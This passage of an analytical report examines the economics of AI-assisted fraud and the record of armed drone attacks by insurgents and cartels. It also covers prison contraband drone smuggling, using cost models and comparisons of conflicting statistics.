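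Offenders can then sell what works. Europol reports that criminals now rent out software that empties cryptocurrency wallets. In another of its cases, seven Latvians ran 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards and offered other criminals the use of the phone numbers. Customers opened more than 49 million online accounts with these numbers before police arrested the group in October 2025. Criminals also steal the keys that let a program use an AI model at a customer's expense. Some resell the keys, and others use them to run attacks billed to the victim, as the French-speaking activist did for a month.

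Finally, the victim can be in another country. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The Latvians' phone numbers belonged to people from more than 80 countries. Police then have to request evidence from abroad, and Europol complains that the data is often gone by the time they do.

Fraudsters could always copy the first message of a scam, but someone had to type the conversation that followed. Language models can now produce that conversation with much less human labor.

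### A fraud campaign in invented numbers

In this made-up example, a fraudster messages 100,000 people at one cent each, and one in a hundred replies. Hiring staff to talk to those 1,000 people costs him $10 per conversation. A chatbot costs 50 cents per conversation but persuades only half as many people to pay. Each victim pays $1,500.

| | Staff | Chatbot | Chatbot with the staff's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
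| People messaged | 100,000 | 100,000 | 733,000 |
| Total cost | $11,000 | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| Cost per person messaged | 11 cents | 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Success rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Victims | 10 | 5 | about 37 |
| Takings | $15,000 | $7,500 | $55,000 |
| Profit | $4,000 | $6,000 | $44,000 |

In the second column, the fraudster earns more even though the chatbot is worse at the job and does half the harm. The harm rises in the third column, where he spends the savings on reaching more people.

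The scammer breaks even when his success rate equals his cost per person divided by his takings per victim. With staff, that rate is $0.11 ÷ $1,500, or about one in 13,600. With the chatbot it is one in 100,000, so he can now afford to pester groups of people who were not worth the trouble before. Anthropic argues similarly that cheaper labour makes marginal hacking targets worth attacking, even though each one yields no more than before. By comparison, a burglar who spends $200 on each attempt and takes $1,500 when he succeeds must succeed more than once in every eight tries to break even.

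In the third column, victims lose $55,000, which is $40,000 more than they would lose if the offenders used staff, the next-best means, instead of AI. The FBI's $893 million corresponds to the full $55,000 because it is the total for crimes in which someone mentioned AI. Nobody knows how much those offenders would have taken without it.

Real campaigns face limits that the table leaves out. A fraudster runs short of fresh phone numbers, phone companies block him, people learn to recognise the trick, and somebody has to launder the money. The conversations also still take some human labour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and people typing prompts by hand. The Chinese dating studio had about one real person for every three personas in its apps, because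 somebody had to appear on live video calls.

The costliest fraud in the FBI's figures, fake cryptocurrency investment, depends mainly on labour. Victims lost $7.2 billion to these schemes in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of them to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work.

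## Counting armed drone attacks by insurgents and cartels

No office collects reports of drone attacks the way the FBI collects complaints about online fraud. Conflict monitors, defence ministries, UN agencies and university researchers keep separate lists and disagree about what belongs on them. The best-known monitor is ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), a non-governmental organisation that records political violence around the world. It counted at least 17 countries where non-state armed groups operated drones in 2025. Some groups may use drones only to film their enemies, so attacks are a better guide to harm. The usual unit is the armed-drone event, which is one recorded attack or attempted attack with a drone that carries a weapon.

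People steered nearly all the drones in this record, so very little of it is misuse of AI, but it shows how quickly criminals and insurgents adopt drones.

### From Hezbollah to Islamic State

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, first encountered drones as a target, when an Israeli drone guided the 1992 airstrike that killed its leader, Abbas al-Musawi. By 1997 its fighters were reportedly intercepting unsecured video from Israeli drones, and that September they used it to ambush a commando unit, killing 12 soldiers. The ambush was Hezbollah's biggest success with drones through 2006. The group flew its own drone over northern Israel in 2004 and launched at least three more during the 2006 war, all of which Israel shot down.

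Hamas, the Palestinian group, followed more slowly, launching at least two drones into Israel during their 2014 war. Israel shot those down too. Until then, even state-backed groups got little from their own drones except surveillance and publicity.

Islamic State had no such sponsor and bought consumer drones instead. In August 2014 it released drone footage of Tabqa air base in Syria, filmed before it captured the base. In the battle for Mosul it used drones to correct artillery fire and to find routes for suicide car bombers. It also dropped explosives from them and sometimes flew them into targets. No group outside a regular army had operated armed drones on that scale before. One committee ran the programme, set common standards and bought equipment through legitimate businesses that served as fronts.

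The group's videos made the attacks look more effective than they were. One from October 2017 shows a drone destroying a Syrian army ammunition depot, but most attacks did limited damage. The drones mainly supported fighters on the ground. Jamming the radio link between pilot and aircraft eventually countered most of the drones.

Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who study terrorists' use of drones, explain this history with punctuated equilibrium, the idea from evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change in short bursts. They see a stable period from the 1990s to 2014, a burst from 2014 to 2018 when Islamic State armed cheap drones in large numbers, and a plateau until 2024 while other groups copied Islamic State. They expect the war in Ukraine to set off the next burst, through fast FPV drones, mass launches and AI-assisted targeting.

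Although methods plateaued, attacks could still be devastating. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small explosive drones to knock out cameras and observation towers along the Gaza border, which helped its fighters break through. The Houthis in Yemen are an acknowledged exception to the plateau, since they were already flying long-range drones that can follow a preset route, the second step on the ladder of autonomy.

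### Myanmar and the Sahel

Myanmar does not fit the plateau well. Resistance groups took up arms after the military coup of February 2021. ACLED dates their first reported use of drones to December 2021 and has recorded more than 2,100 of their drone strikes since then, at over 600 places. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, puts Myanmar among the countries with the highest rates of drone use by such groups in the world. An expert consulted by War on the Rocks thought the drones gave the resistance an edge against the army's fortified bases and supply lines.

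Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage could reply that the resistance was spreading a known method. Their account would then still hold, but a plateau that allows for 2,100 strikes in one country doesn't help predict how many attacks to expect.

Myanmar is also a rare case in which insurgents' use of drones fell. According to ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific*, the army had caught up by late 2024 and the resistance was using fewer drones. With China's support, the army had closed a border gate and blocked supplies, and resistance groups could no longer buy even batteries. Jamming also brought their drones down on residential areas, which gave them another reason to stop.

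Evidence from the Sahel, the belt of Africa south of the Sahara, is thinner. During the plateau, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, JNIM, used drones for scouting and planning. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key part in four simultaneous attacks on the army in nearby Nigeria by Islamic State's West African branch in late October 2025. The incident data on African groups in *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups* (Morais Figueiredo, 2024) cover January 2018 to June 2023, ending more than two years before those attacks.

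### The rise in Colombia and Mexico

Amaya reports that ACLED recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America between 2018 and 21 August 2026, more than 72% of them after 1 January 2025. That is about 190 events in the seven years to the end of 2024, or roughly two a month, and about 480 in the next twenty months, or 24 a month.

Colombia accounts for much of the rise. *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), from the UN's mine-clearance service, UNMAS, traces drones there to 2018, when armed groups used them to watch over coca crops near the Ecuadorian border. The army reported intercepting two armed drones in the same area a year later. But ACLED recorded only one attack in 2023, then 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted 0, 61 and 333 in the same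 years. Attacks also spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

A UN (2026) bulletin on the first five months of 2026 lists 121 incidents, which killed 21 people and wounded 145. The army and police were the targets in 60% of the incidents, and homes in 12%.

Mexican cartels started earlier. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) reports 221 incidents over the five years, based on public information. The research was done at NCITE, a terrorism research centre in Nebraska funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, 27 of the incidents were fatal, with 77 people killed in total. Most of the attacks took place in central Mexico, especially Michoacán and Guerrero.

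The timing of the Latin American surge fits the idea of a new burst of attacks after Ukraine, but the technology used mostly doesn't. Of the UN's 121 incidents, three involved drones that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable, and two were "swarm" attacks, in which several drones operate together under one command centre. The largest described used at least 15 drones and wounded two soldiers. The UN did not single out the technology used in the other incidents, and UNMAS describes the drones in Colombia as mainly remotely operated. So far, most of the surge looks like Islamic State's method of a decade ago spreading to new places.

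UNMAS thinks the jump in 2024 is probably linked to the suspension of a ceasefire that March. If so, the number of drone attacks partly reflects how much fighting there is, and would fall in a truce even if the groups kept all their drones.

### Why the figures disagree

The largest of five published figures for drone attacks in Colombia is more than fifty times the smallest, though some cover different periods. ZN.UA's *Drones Out of the Jungle* reports the largest, and ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026) reports a count by the Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank.

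| Who counted | What the figure covers | Period | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED, via The Guardian | Drone attacks that ACLED recorded | 2025 | 149 |
| Defence ministry, via UNMAS | "Effective" attacks on security forces | 2025 | 333 |
| Defence ministry, via ZN.UA | All recorded attacks with armed drones | 2025 | 8,395 |
| UN | Incidents with explosives, whoever the target | January to May 2026 | 121 |
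| Ideas for Peace, via ABC News | Drone attacks by armed groups | January to September 2026 | 323 |

Latin America Reports' *Colombia’s top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones* (2026) explains that an "effective" attack is one that hit its target or caused damage. By that definition, 333 of 8,395 attempts succeeded, or 4%. That figure is useful as a success rate only if we know what the other 8,062 were. They may include drones that troops jammed, drones that crashed on the way, and drones that soldiers merely saw. A minister could cite the 333 to reassure people or the 8,395 to ask for money, and in early 2026 the Colombian government was trying to buy a national anti-drone system for about $1.7 billion.

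For 2024 alone, UNMAS gives both 61 effective attacks and 119 officially reported incidents. An analyst who compared 119 with the next year's 333 would find that attacks had nearly tripled, but the ministry's own figures show a rise of 445%.

The think tank's numbers seem to follow the ministry's definition. Radio Santa Fe's *En Colombia cada 20 horas se registra un ataque con drones* (2026) reports 716 attacks since 2023, including 318 in 2026. The remaining 398, from 2023 to 2025, are close to the 394 that the ministry's three figures add up to. Rodríguez Sánchez (2026), in *318 ataques con drones contra la Fuerza Pública en 2026*, describes the 318 as attacks on the security forces. Such a count leaves out attacks on homes, schools and rival gangs, which made up much of the UN's 121.

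Growth rates are even easier to get wrong. The UN reported that attacks "increased by 146%" between January and May 2026. Its monthly figures are 13, 22, 25, 29 and 32, so the 146% compares May, the busiest month, with January, the quietest. B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026), a Danish agency report, quotes Colombia's ombudswoman giving the same 146% as the increase over the first five months of 2025. The 2026 figures total 121, so the 2025 total would have to be about 49, and a rise from 49 to 121 is 147%. More likely, somebody mistook one comparison for the other.

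Two other figures compare the same months of each year. The Ideas for Peace count for January to September rose by 95%, and Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia* (2026) reports a 140% rise for 7 August to 11 November. The first is more reliable because it covers nine months, and because the second begins on the day a new president promising a crackdown took office.

Wrongly attributing an attack to drones can also distort the death toll. On 21 August 2025 an explosion in Colombia destroyed a police helicopter and killed 13 officers. The president blamed a drone, but investigators concluded that it was a bomb buried near a landing site, according to The Brazilian Report's *Is drone warfare becoming the new normal in Latin America?* UNMAS's paper, published the following year, still leaves both causes open, and ZN.UA attributes the explosion to an FPV drone. Counter-IED Report's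 *Colombia* cites a government total of 20 people killed by drones in 2025, so wrongly adding these 13 deaths could raise that year's toll by about two thirds.

Other death tolls conflict more seriously. Grey Dynamics' *Colombia Drone Warfare* reports 17 confirmed deaths between April 2024 and October 2025, while Newser's *Colombian militias turn cheap drones into deadly weapons* cites a military figure of nearly 60 soldiers and police killed over a similar period. UNMAS reports that casualties among soldiers "due to this cause" doubled from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025. The ministry counted no drone attacks in 2023, so the 464 must include other causes and can't be used as a drone toll.

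The main gap in the Mexican data is the attacker's identity. NCITE links 42 of its 221 incidents to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and about 28 to La Nueva Familia Michoacana, but 136 have no identified group. A ranking of cartels by drone use is therefore based on well under half the incidents, and it favours groups that film their attacks or operate where reporters can reach them.

The missing names also undermine a much-quoted share. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the 221 attacks amount to about 13% of all drone attacks by organisations that the United States lists as foreign terrorists, but nobody can know that a listed cartel carried out the 136 with no named group. The share also implies a world total of about 1,700 attacks, fewer than Myanmar's resistance alone has carried out, because Washington does not list those groups.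 Whether to include them is partly a political question, since many people regard them as fighting a military dictatorship. War on the Rocks puts more than 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups in the Middle East and North Africa. If that share took Myanmar's 2,100 strikes into account, there would have to be about 19,000 attacks in the region, so the two figures probably come from lists with different groups or years.

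Attack totals depend as much on what counts as one incident as on which attacks are listed. Over 72 hours in March 2024, La Nueva Familia Michoacana attacked several towns. NCITE counts 15 incidents, three quarters of the group's total for the year, but someone else could reasonably count one campaign. According to the report's summary, the group dropped more than 20 explosive devices, while the centre's staff said more than 40 at a seminar. When two accounts from one research centre differ that much, small differences between countries' totals mean very little.

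Press coverage can make drone attacks seem more or less common than they are. Reporters will tend to cover a larger share of drone attacks than of shootings, because drone attacks are more newsworthy. But much of the bombing happens in remote villages, and people who fear a cartel don't call newspapers. This underreporting may help explain why ACLED has fewer than half as many attacks as the Colombian ministry, which hears about attacks on its own troops directly. Coverage can also get details wrong. When a drone attack damaged vehicles at the prosecutor's office in Tijuana in October 2025, the Texas radio station KEDT (2026) reported three drones, while Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* describes one.

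### Do Latin American gangs crash drones into targets?

Experts disagree even about whether organised crime in Latin America has used kamikaze drones, which fly into the target and explode. In September 2026 the experts whom Amaya consulted agreed that there had been no reports of it. But Brookings had already described criminals in Mexico who didn't need precise aim because they could crash an explosive drone into a car or a rival's drug laboratory.

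Several reports support Brookings's claim. The Miami Herald reported that an explosive drone hit Ecuador's La Roca prison in September 2024. NCITE found that the Jalisco cartel had adopted first-person-view (FPV) drones that detonate on contact. In Colombia, local media reported a first kamikaze drone attack by a criminal group in August 2026, according to ZN.UA. Some weeks later, three such drones hit an air-traffic radar at Candelaria. Radio Santa Fe attributes that attack to dissidents of the FARC, the guerrilla army that signed a peace agreement in 2016.

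The experts may have been thinking of purpose-built military weapons, or may not have counted Colombian guerrillas as organised crime. Either way, their statement is too broad. Dropping explosives is still the usual method, though, and a crash is not evidence of autonomy, since either a pilot or software can steer a drone into a wall.

### What the attackers gain

A sceptic could look at these figures and conclude that armed drones give criminals little advantage. They kill few people.

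| | Attacks | People killed | Killed per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, criminal groups, 2021 to 2025 | 221 | 77 | 0.35 |
| Colombia, armed groups, January to May 2026 | 121 | 21 | 0.17 |
| Haiti, security forces, March 2025 to January 2026 | 141 operations | 1,243 | 8.8 |

Drones account for about one in 2,000 homicides in Mexico, which has had roughly 30,000 a year, and about one in 250 in Colombia, which has around 13,000.

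The third row, which Amaya takes from Human Rights Watch, shows that small drones can kill many people when a government uses them against gangs in a crowded city. The low figures for cartels and guerrillas must therefore be partly due to skill, equipment or intention, not a limit of the drones themselves. One operation may involve several drones, so the gap per flight is probably smaller than the gap per operation.

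Piloted drones may already do more harm per person in Colombia, a badly affected country, than AI-related fraud does in the United States. At $10 million a life, Colombia's 21 deaths in five months amount to $210 million, or about $500 million a year. American victims who mentioned AI to the FBI lost $893 million in 2025, but the United States has more than six times as many people. The Colombian estimate doesn't include the wounded.

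Killing may not be the main purpose of cartel drone attacks. *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Håvard Haugstvedt's study of 44 documented drone incidents involving Mexican cartels between 2017 and 2024. Islamic State and the Houthis mostly attacked military and security targets, whereas the cartels hit civilians and private property far more often. Haugstvedt interprets this as deliberate signalling. An attack on a farming village weakens support for a rival, shows who controls the area, and gives the cartel footage to circulate.

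Bad aim could also explain why cartel drones hit civilians. UNMAS notes that drones in Colombia sometimes release explosives by accident, and a bomb meant for gunmen in a village may well land on a house. But Islamic State's drones were also crude, and its attacks fell mostly on soldiers, which suggests that the cartels are choosing their targets differently. Doctor and colleagues also found, in a much larger set of cases, that cartels most often attack civilians, community defence forces and rivals. Haugstvedt's sample does lean towards well-documented attacks, with two groups accounting for 32 of his 44 incidents but only about a third of NCITE's 221.

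In Colombia, by contrast, soldiers and police bear most of the attacks, but UNMAS sees a similar motive. The groups seem to be trying to control the corridors along which they move drugs and illegally mined gold, rather than to defeat the state.

The largest claimed effect of these attacks is displacement. Brookings reports that the Jalisco cartel regularly bombed rural Michoacán from drones to overcome local support for its enemies, and drove out tens of thousands of people. In Catatumbo, on Colombia's border with Venezuela, more than 54,000 people fled, and CSIS judges that drones probably played a considerable part. If drones caused even a tenth of those departures, counting deaths would miss most of their effect.

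Armed groups emptied villages long before they had drones, by sending gunmen to threaten people and burn houses. Drones therefore add to displacement only when they drive out people who would have stayed if the group had sent gunmen instead. They probably add the most where a rival gang or self-defence force holds the village, because gunmen would have to fight their way in, while a pilot can attack from some kilometres away and the group risks fewer fighters. In an undefended village, drones may add almost nothing. A study could test this by comparing displacement in villages that faced drones with displacement in similar villages that faced only gunmen.

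Mexican cartels still mostly use means other than drones to assassinate people. Brookings found in early 2026 that assassination by drone had not yet become widespread in Mexico, but it expects that to change soon.

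## Estimating cost against the next-best means

Cartels that own armed drones presumably keep to other methods of assassination because those are cheaper or more reliable. To check this, an analyst has to estimate the cost of the crime by each method. The cost of a drone trip is the running expenses, such as wages and fuel, plus the price of the aircraft multiplied by the chance of losing it. A $1,000 drone that crashes on one trip in ten adds an average of $100 to the cost of each trip. The analyst can then compare the total with the cost of using a courier, a bribed guard or a gunman, calculated the same way.

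### What drones cost

DJI's first Phantom went on sale in 2013 for $629, or $867 in 2025 money. It flew for 15 minutes and had a control range of 300 metres. The Mavic 4 Pro, DJI's 2025 flagship, costs a little under $2,500, flies for 51 minutes and has a control range of more than 20 miles (32 km). The best consumer model has become more expensive, but its pilot can now stand about a hundred times as far away.

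Prices have fallen most for FPV drones. Workshops in Ukraine assemble a basic one for less than $500, partly because it lacks most of a Mavic's sensors and flight software. Control through a fibre-optic cable adds $200 or more, and software that locks on to a chosen target adds a few hundred dollars. These are wartime prices in a country that planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, so a gang that wants ten may well pay more. An FPV drone is also harder to fly, so some of the money saved on the machine goes towards a skilled pilot.

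The price of a drone has not been much of an obstacle for years to anyone who can afford a used car. Most of the cost of a drone crime now comes from labour, lost cargo and the risk of arrest.

### Flying contraband into prisons

Smuggling into prisons is the clearest case of criminals making money with drones. The prison and probation service for England and Wales (HMPPS, 2026) recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, down 13% from 1,712. Canada's federal prisons had 839 in 2025-26, down from 1,064, according to the radio station CJME. Georgia's state prisons reported a record 71 in one month in late 2025, according to Good Morning America. In Ecuador, people have tried to fly nearly 600 drones to El Encuentro prison since construction began there in 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Low-Cost Drones* (2026).

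None of these figures is a count of deliveries. HMPPS includes a drone only if staff saw it, treats several drones seen together as one incident, and includes drones that crashed or only took pictures. The British government has refused to say how many of the 1,712 incidents involved drugs or weapons (Parallel Parliament, *Prisons*, 2026). HMPPS also warns that a rise may only mean closer reporting. A fall could equally mean that staff were looking less. Drug finds in the same prisons rose by 1% while drone incidents fell, so any drugs that stopped coming by air may have been smuggled in another way.

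American claims are much higher. Dixon (2025), in *Defending Against Drones*, told the Senate that there are attempts at hundreds of US facilities every day. Even one attempt a day at each of 200 prisons would make 73,000 a year, almost fifty times the figure for England and Wales. Dixon was speaking for the American Correctional Association, which wanted Congress to let prisons use counter-drone equipment. Georgia's records work out to only about 850 a year for the whole state.

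Criminals fly drugs into prisons because the drugs sell for much more there. ROCU, the police unit for organised crime in north-west England, investigated two men whose drones made over 50 flights into six prisons. The drugs it recovered were worth £31,000 to £38,000 outside and £94,000 to £295,000 inside, three to eight times as much. Andy Slaughter, who chairs the House of Commons Justice Committee, told SW Londoner that dealers might make 100 times the profit. The two figures can both be roughly right, because the first compares prices and the second compares profits. A dealer who buys drugs for £30,000 and sells them outside for £33,000 makes £3,000. If he sells them inside for eight times the outside price, he makes £234,000, or 78 times the profit.

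Single loads can be valuable. According to Northamptonshire Police, a package that an officer found at a prison in 2021 held heroin and cannabis worth £37,700 inside the prison. CTV News' *Drugs discovered at N.B. prison in December were dropped by drone* reports a load worth C$405,500, and Fox News' *Attempted drone incursion at Virginia prison leads to $324K contraband haul* (2026) describes another that included methamphetamine and 17 phones. But officials publicise their largest seizures. The gang in Shine's *Gang jailed for ‘large scale’ prison smuggling operation using drones* (2017) moved about £370,000 of goods in 49 flights and four throws over the wall, or roughly £7,000 a time.

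These values are rough estimates. Canada's prison service, quoted by cUAS Hub, says that "institutional value" depends on several internal factors and changes over time. DroneDJ reported that in another English case, an expert witness valued the drugs from 20 flights at between £347,000 and £1.7 million.

### The break-even loss rate

Leaving arrest aside, suppose that a failed flight loses both the drone and its cargo. The smuggler breaks even when

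loss rate = (S − E) ÷ (S + D)

where S is what a successful flight brings in, E is what he spends on every flight, including the cargo if he owns it, and D is the price of the drone.

Some smugglers fly other people's goods for a fee. The Metropolitan Police's *Drone gang behind majority of London prison drops jailed* describes a seven-person team of pilots, co-pilots, drivers and lookouts who made over 50 drops in three months. Their leader received more than £30,000 for the flights, according to LBC, or about £600 a drop. Dealers who send their own drugs risk more on each flight but also keep the mark-up.

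The table uses that £600 fee and the £37,700 package. It assumes that the dealer paid a third of the prison price for his drugs, the least favourable ratio in the ROCU case, and that a driver, a lookout and fuel cost £200 a flight. The £1,000 drone price is also an assumption. The £6,000 price comes from the Justice Committee of the UK Parliament, which reported in October 2025 that investigators had recovered a drone at that price that could hold four loads at once.

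| Smuggler | Takings from a successful flight | Spent on every flight | Price of drone | Break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot who charges per drop | £600 | £200 | £1,000 | 25% |
| Same pilot, four loads per flight | £2,400 | £200 | £6,000 | 26% |
| Dealer with his own drugs | £37,700 | £12,800 | £1,000 | 64% |
| Same dealer, dearer drone | £37,700 | £12,800 | £6,000 | 57% |

The dealer's break-even rate depends mainly on the mark-up, so a drone at six times the price hardly matters. When the cargo is worth far more than the drone, the rate approaches 1 − 1/m, where m is the prison price divided by the outside price. That gives 67% for a threefold mark-up and 88% for an eightfold one.

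Actual losses seem to be well below that. ROCU seized 11 drones from the two men who made over 50 flights, though at least three of those drones were in cars. An earlier gang made 55 drops, and 11 of its drones either crashed or were seized by police before take-off, according to Police Professional's *Drugs into prison drone gang sentenced to 40 years*. A US indictment alleges at least 38 drops with six drones, according to ABC Audio's *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026). Even if all six were lost, that would be about one for every six drops.

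These cases suggest that drones are lost on 16% to 22% of flights. The true rate is probably lower, because police know exactly how many drones they hold but find evidence of only some flights. Cargo losses may be higher, since officers can pick up a dropped parcel even when the drone gets home safely.

At a loss rate of 20%, the dealer makes a large profit and the hired pilot clears about £80 a flight. If the £30,000 was the London gang's whole income, each member made about £4,300 for three months of night work. Prisons could therefore put pilots out of business fairly easily at today's fees, but dealers can afford to pay more. If half of all flights failed, the fee would have to rise from £600 to £1,400 for the pilot to break even, which is still small compared with a £37,700 load.

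The National Audit Office's *The costs of tackling drug harms in prisons* (2026) puts spending on window grilles, netting and similar defences at about £40 million in 2025-26 across 34 prisons, or about £1.2 million each on average. If the work lasts ten years, it costs about £2,300 for each of the 1,712 drone incidents a year, less than the value of a typical load. That makes the UCL delegates' claim that barriers are affordable look reasonable, but it is less clear whether they work. Snow brought down the netting over about half of Brixton prison, and repairing only part of it took a year and cost around £60,000.

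### What a drone adds to the older routes

The Justice Committee found that drones were not the most common way to smuggle goods into prison. Smugglers also throw parcels over the wall, use the post, send visitors and bribe staff. The officer in the Metropolitan Police's *Gang sentenced for prison smuggling operation* earned about £400 to £600 per package, nearly the same as the London gang's fee per drop, so a drone has no obvious price advantage over a corrupt officer.

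A drone does carry more and reach more prisons. Police caught one of that gang's visitors passing a package with nearly 80 grams of cannabis resin. According to Corrections1, staff at Fort Dix, a US federal prison, intercepted a drone drop with a 46-pound bag, about 260 times the weight of that resin. A corrupt officer works in one prison, whereas the London drone gang served at least eight.

Witnesses told the committee that when prisons close one route, smugglers turn to another. So some of what now comes by drone would have come over the wall or through the gate anyway. The total value of drone loads overstates what drones have added, and nobody has measured by how much.

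Traffickers were flying drugs into Brazilian prisons by 2014, and thevergetoday's *Drones prisons smuggling contraband* lists cases from Australia and South Carolina in the same year. The Phantom had been on sale for about a year. Its 300-metre range was too short for many other crimes, but it was enough to get over a prison wall from a nearby road or field. The buyers were in a known place and the goods were light. If a flight failed, the smuggler lost a parcel and an aircraft, but he was already outside the fence. He also needed no weapon, whereas Islamic State had to build a supply network before it could arm similar drones in large numbers.

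### Lookouts and border loads

Texas sensors detected 1,216 drone incursions along the Mexican border between April 2024 and April 2025, and Wilson (2025) told the Senate that this was a fraction of the real number. Criminal groups use drones there to watch border officers and time the movement of contraband and people. Torphy and Hardee (2025), in federal testimony two months later, also listed monitoring the police among criminal uses. The Texas figure does not separate surveillance flights from deliveries.

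A lookout drone is cheap to run because it has no cargo to lose and usually comes back. If a $2,500 aircraft lasts 200 flights, it costs $12.50 a flight before batteries and the pilot's time. The next-best means is a person on a hill with a phone, who is also cheap. The drone is most useful where a person couldn't see over the next ridge or would be easy to arrest.

For cargo, drones compete with lorries and boats. Moving 500 kilos of hashish takes one lorry, or 25 drone flights with the 20-kilo loads that traffickers flew from Morocco to Spain. If police stop one trip in ten by either method, the average loss is 50 kilos. But the lorry's owner loses all 500 kilos one time in ten, while the drone operator almost never does. That matters to a small trafficker who could not survive one big seizure, but less to a large trafficker, who can spread the risk over many lorries.

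### Guns, cars and hired attackers

In violent crime the older methods are much stronger competitors. A gunman can reuse his gun, and many attackers already have a car. Attackers can also hire someone through what Europol calls "violence as a service", in which networks pay people, many of them teenagers recruited online, to threaten, injure or kill. Like a robot, a recruit lets the organiser stay away from the crime, but a recruit can also open doors, climb stairs and change the plan.

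The fees are hard to establish from advertisements, because a recruiter can simply refuse to pay a teenager who is in custody. Payments to smugglers are better documented. In the Metropolitan Police's case of the corrupt officer, one courier took cash payments that included £500 and went to prison for two years. Another received at least £2,300 and got two years and ten months. Attackers presumably want more, but these sums suggest that an organiser can pass the risk to someone else cheaply.

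In the following invented example, a hired attacker costs $5,000 per attempt and a drone crew costs $3,000, including the aircraft and its weapon.

| | Unguarded house | Guarded compound |
|---|---|---|
| Hired attacker succeeds | 4 times in 5 | 1 time in 20 |
| Cost per success | $6,250 | $100,000 |
| Drone crew succeeds | 1 time in 4 | 1 time in 5 |
| Cost per success | $12,000 | $15,000 |

The drone crew costs less per attempt, but a human attacker is the better option at the house because he can walk up to the door. At the compound, guards and walls make his job sixteen times as hard and barely affect the drone. Most targets of ordinary crime, such as a shopkeeper, a parked car or a rival on the street, are more like the house. A robot doing these jobs would have to beat a person who is already cheap and adaptable.

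When armed groups in Colombia and Michoacán attack army bases or rival-held villages, their situation is closer to that of the compound. Even at the 4% success rate implied by the Colombian ministry's broadest total, a group would spend only $12,500 on $500 drones for each success, which is cheap if the alternative is a ground assault.

### Explosives, safety and publicity

Cheaper drones do not help an attacker who cannot get explosives. Explosives have their own suppliers, dangers and police attention, so they belong on a separate line of the estimate.

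England's smuggling gangs have drones and pilots good enough to deliver to a particular cell window. Yet in 2025 HMPPS's head of security described the delivery of firearms or explosives by drone to the Justice Committee as a prospect that worried him. In March 2026, police in Ecuador intercepted a drone carrying explosives to a prison in Machala, according to Diálogo Américas' *Drones*. The price of drones can't explain the difference. Access to explosives might, but so might motive, because gang wars have killed more than 680 inmates in Ecuador's prisons since 2018.

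Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. In 2019 a man there used a DJI drone to drop home-made bombs on his former girlfriend's house. Drones have become far more capable since then, but such attacks are still rare. If the drones' limited capability had been the main obstacle, there should have been many more by now.

The table also leaves out safety and publicity, which offenders value. An organiser who hires strangers is already fairly safe, so the protection a drone gives is worth most to groups that would otherwise send their own members. Publicity matters most to groups that want to frighten people, and a drone can film its own attack. In the invented example, a group that valued the footage and its members' safety at more than $5,750 per successful attack would choose the drone even against the unguarded house.

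## Estimating the skill barrier and how far AI lowers it

Anyone who can afford a used car can afford a capable drone, so price cannot explain why armed drones are common among cartels and insurgents but rare among lone offenders. Skill may explain more. A group that uses drones regularly needs pilots, technicians, and someone to buy a steady supply of aircraft and parts. It also needs a programmer if it wants a drone to do something the manufacturer did not intend. Manufacturers have already removed much of this work.

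| Skill | What consumer products have removed | What a group still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Levelling, holding position, returning home, following a subject | Flying FPV drones, and coping with jamming and bad weather |
| Maintaining | Most repairs, since a buyer can replace a broken camera drone | Keeping dozens of aircraft and batteries ready far from any shop |
| Organising supply | Nearly all the effort of buying one or two | Buying hundreds, or buying any after a government closes the border |
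| Writing control software | All of it for ordinary flight, because the autopilot comes with the drone | Anything the manufacturer does not offer |

Prison smugglers need only what the middle column describes. The gang jailed in 2017 made 49 flights years before anyone could ask a chatbot for advice, so the skill barrier to smuggling was already low.

FPV drones partly reverse this progress, because they leave most of the flying to the pilot.

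### How groups acquired the rest

The Jalisco cartel trained its own drone specialists. A former member known as "Lima" told a podcast that, after his training, the cartel selected him for a 15-member drone team in remote mountain camps, according to Counter-IED Report's *Former Jalisco cartel member details use of explosive drones by elite unit*. One man's story is weak evidence, but analysts quoted in Grey Dynamics' *Mexican Cartels* see the same specialisation spreading to other cartels. Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-Narcotics in the Age of Digital Cartels* (2026) relays Angi English's argument that technology, including dedicated drone operators, now holds the Jalisco cartel together better than any leader could. If she is right, killing the leader would do little to the drone programme, and arresting those 15 people might do more, at least until the cartel trained replacements.

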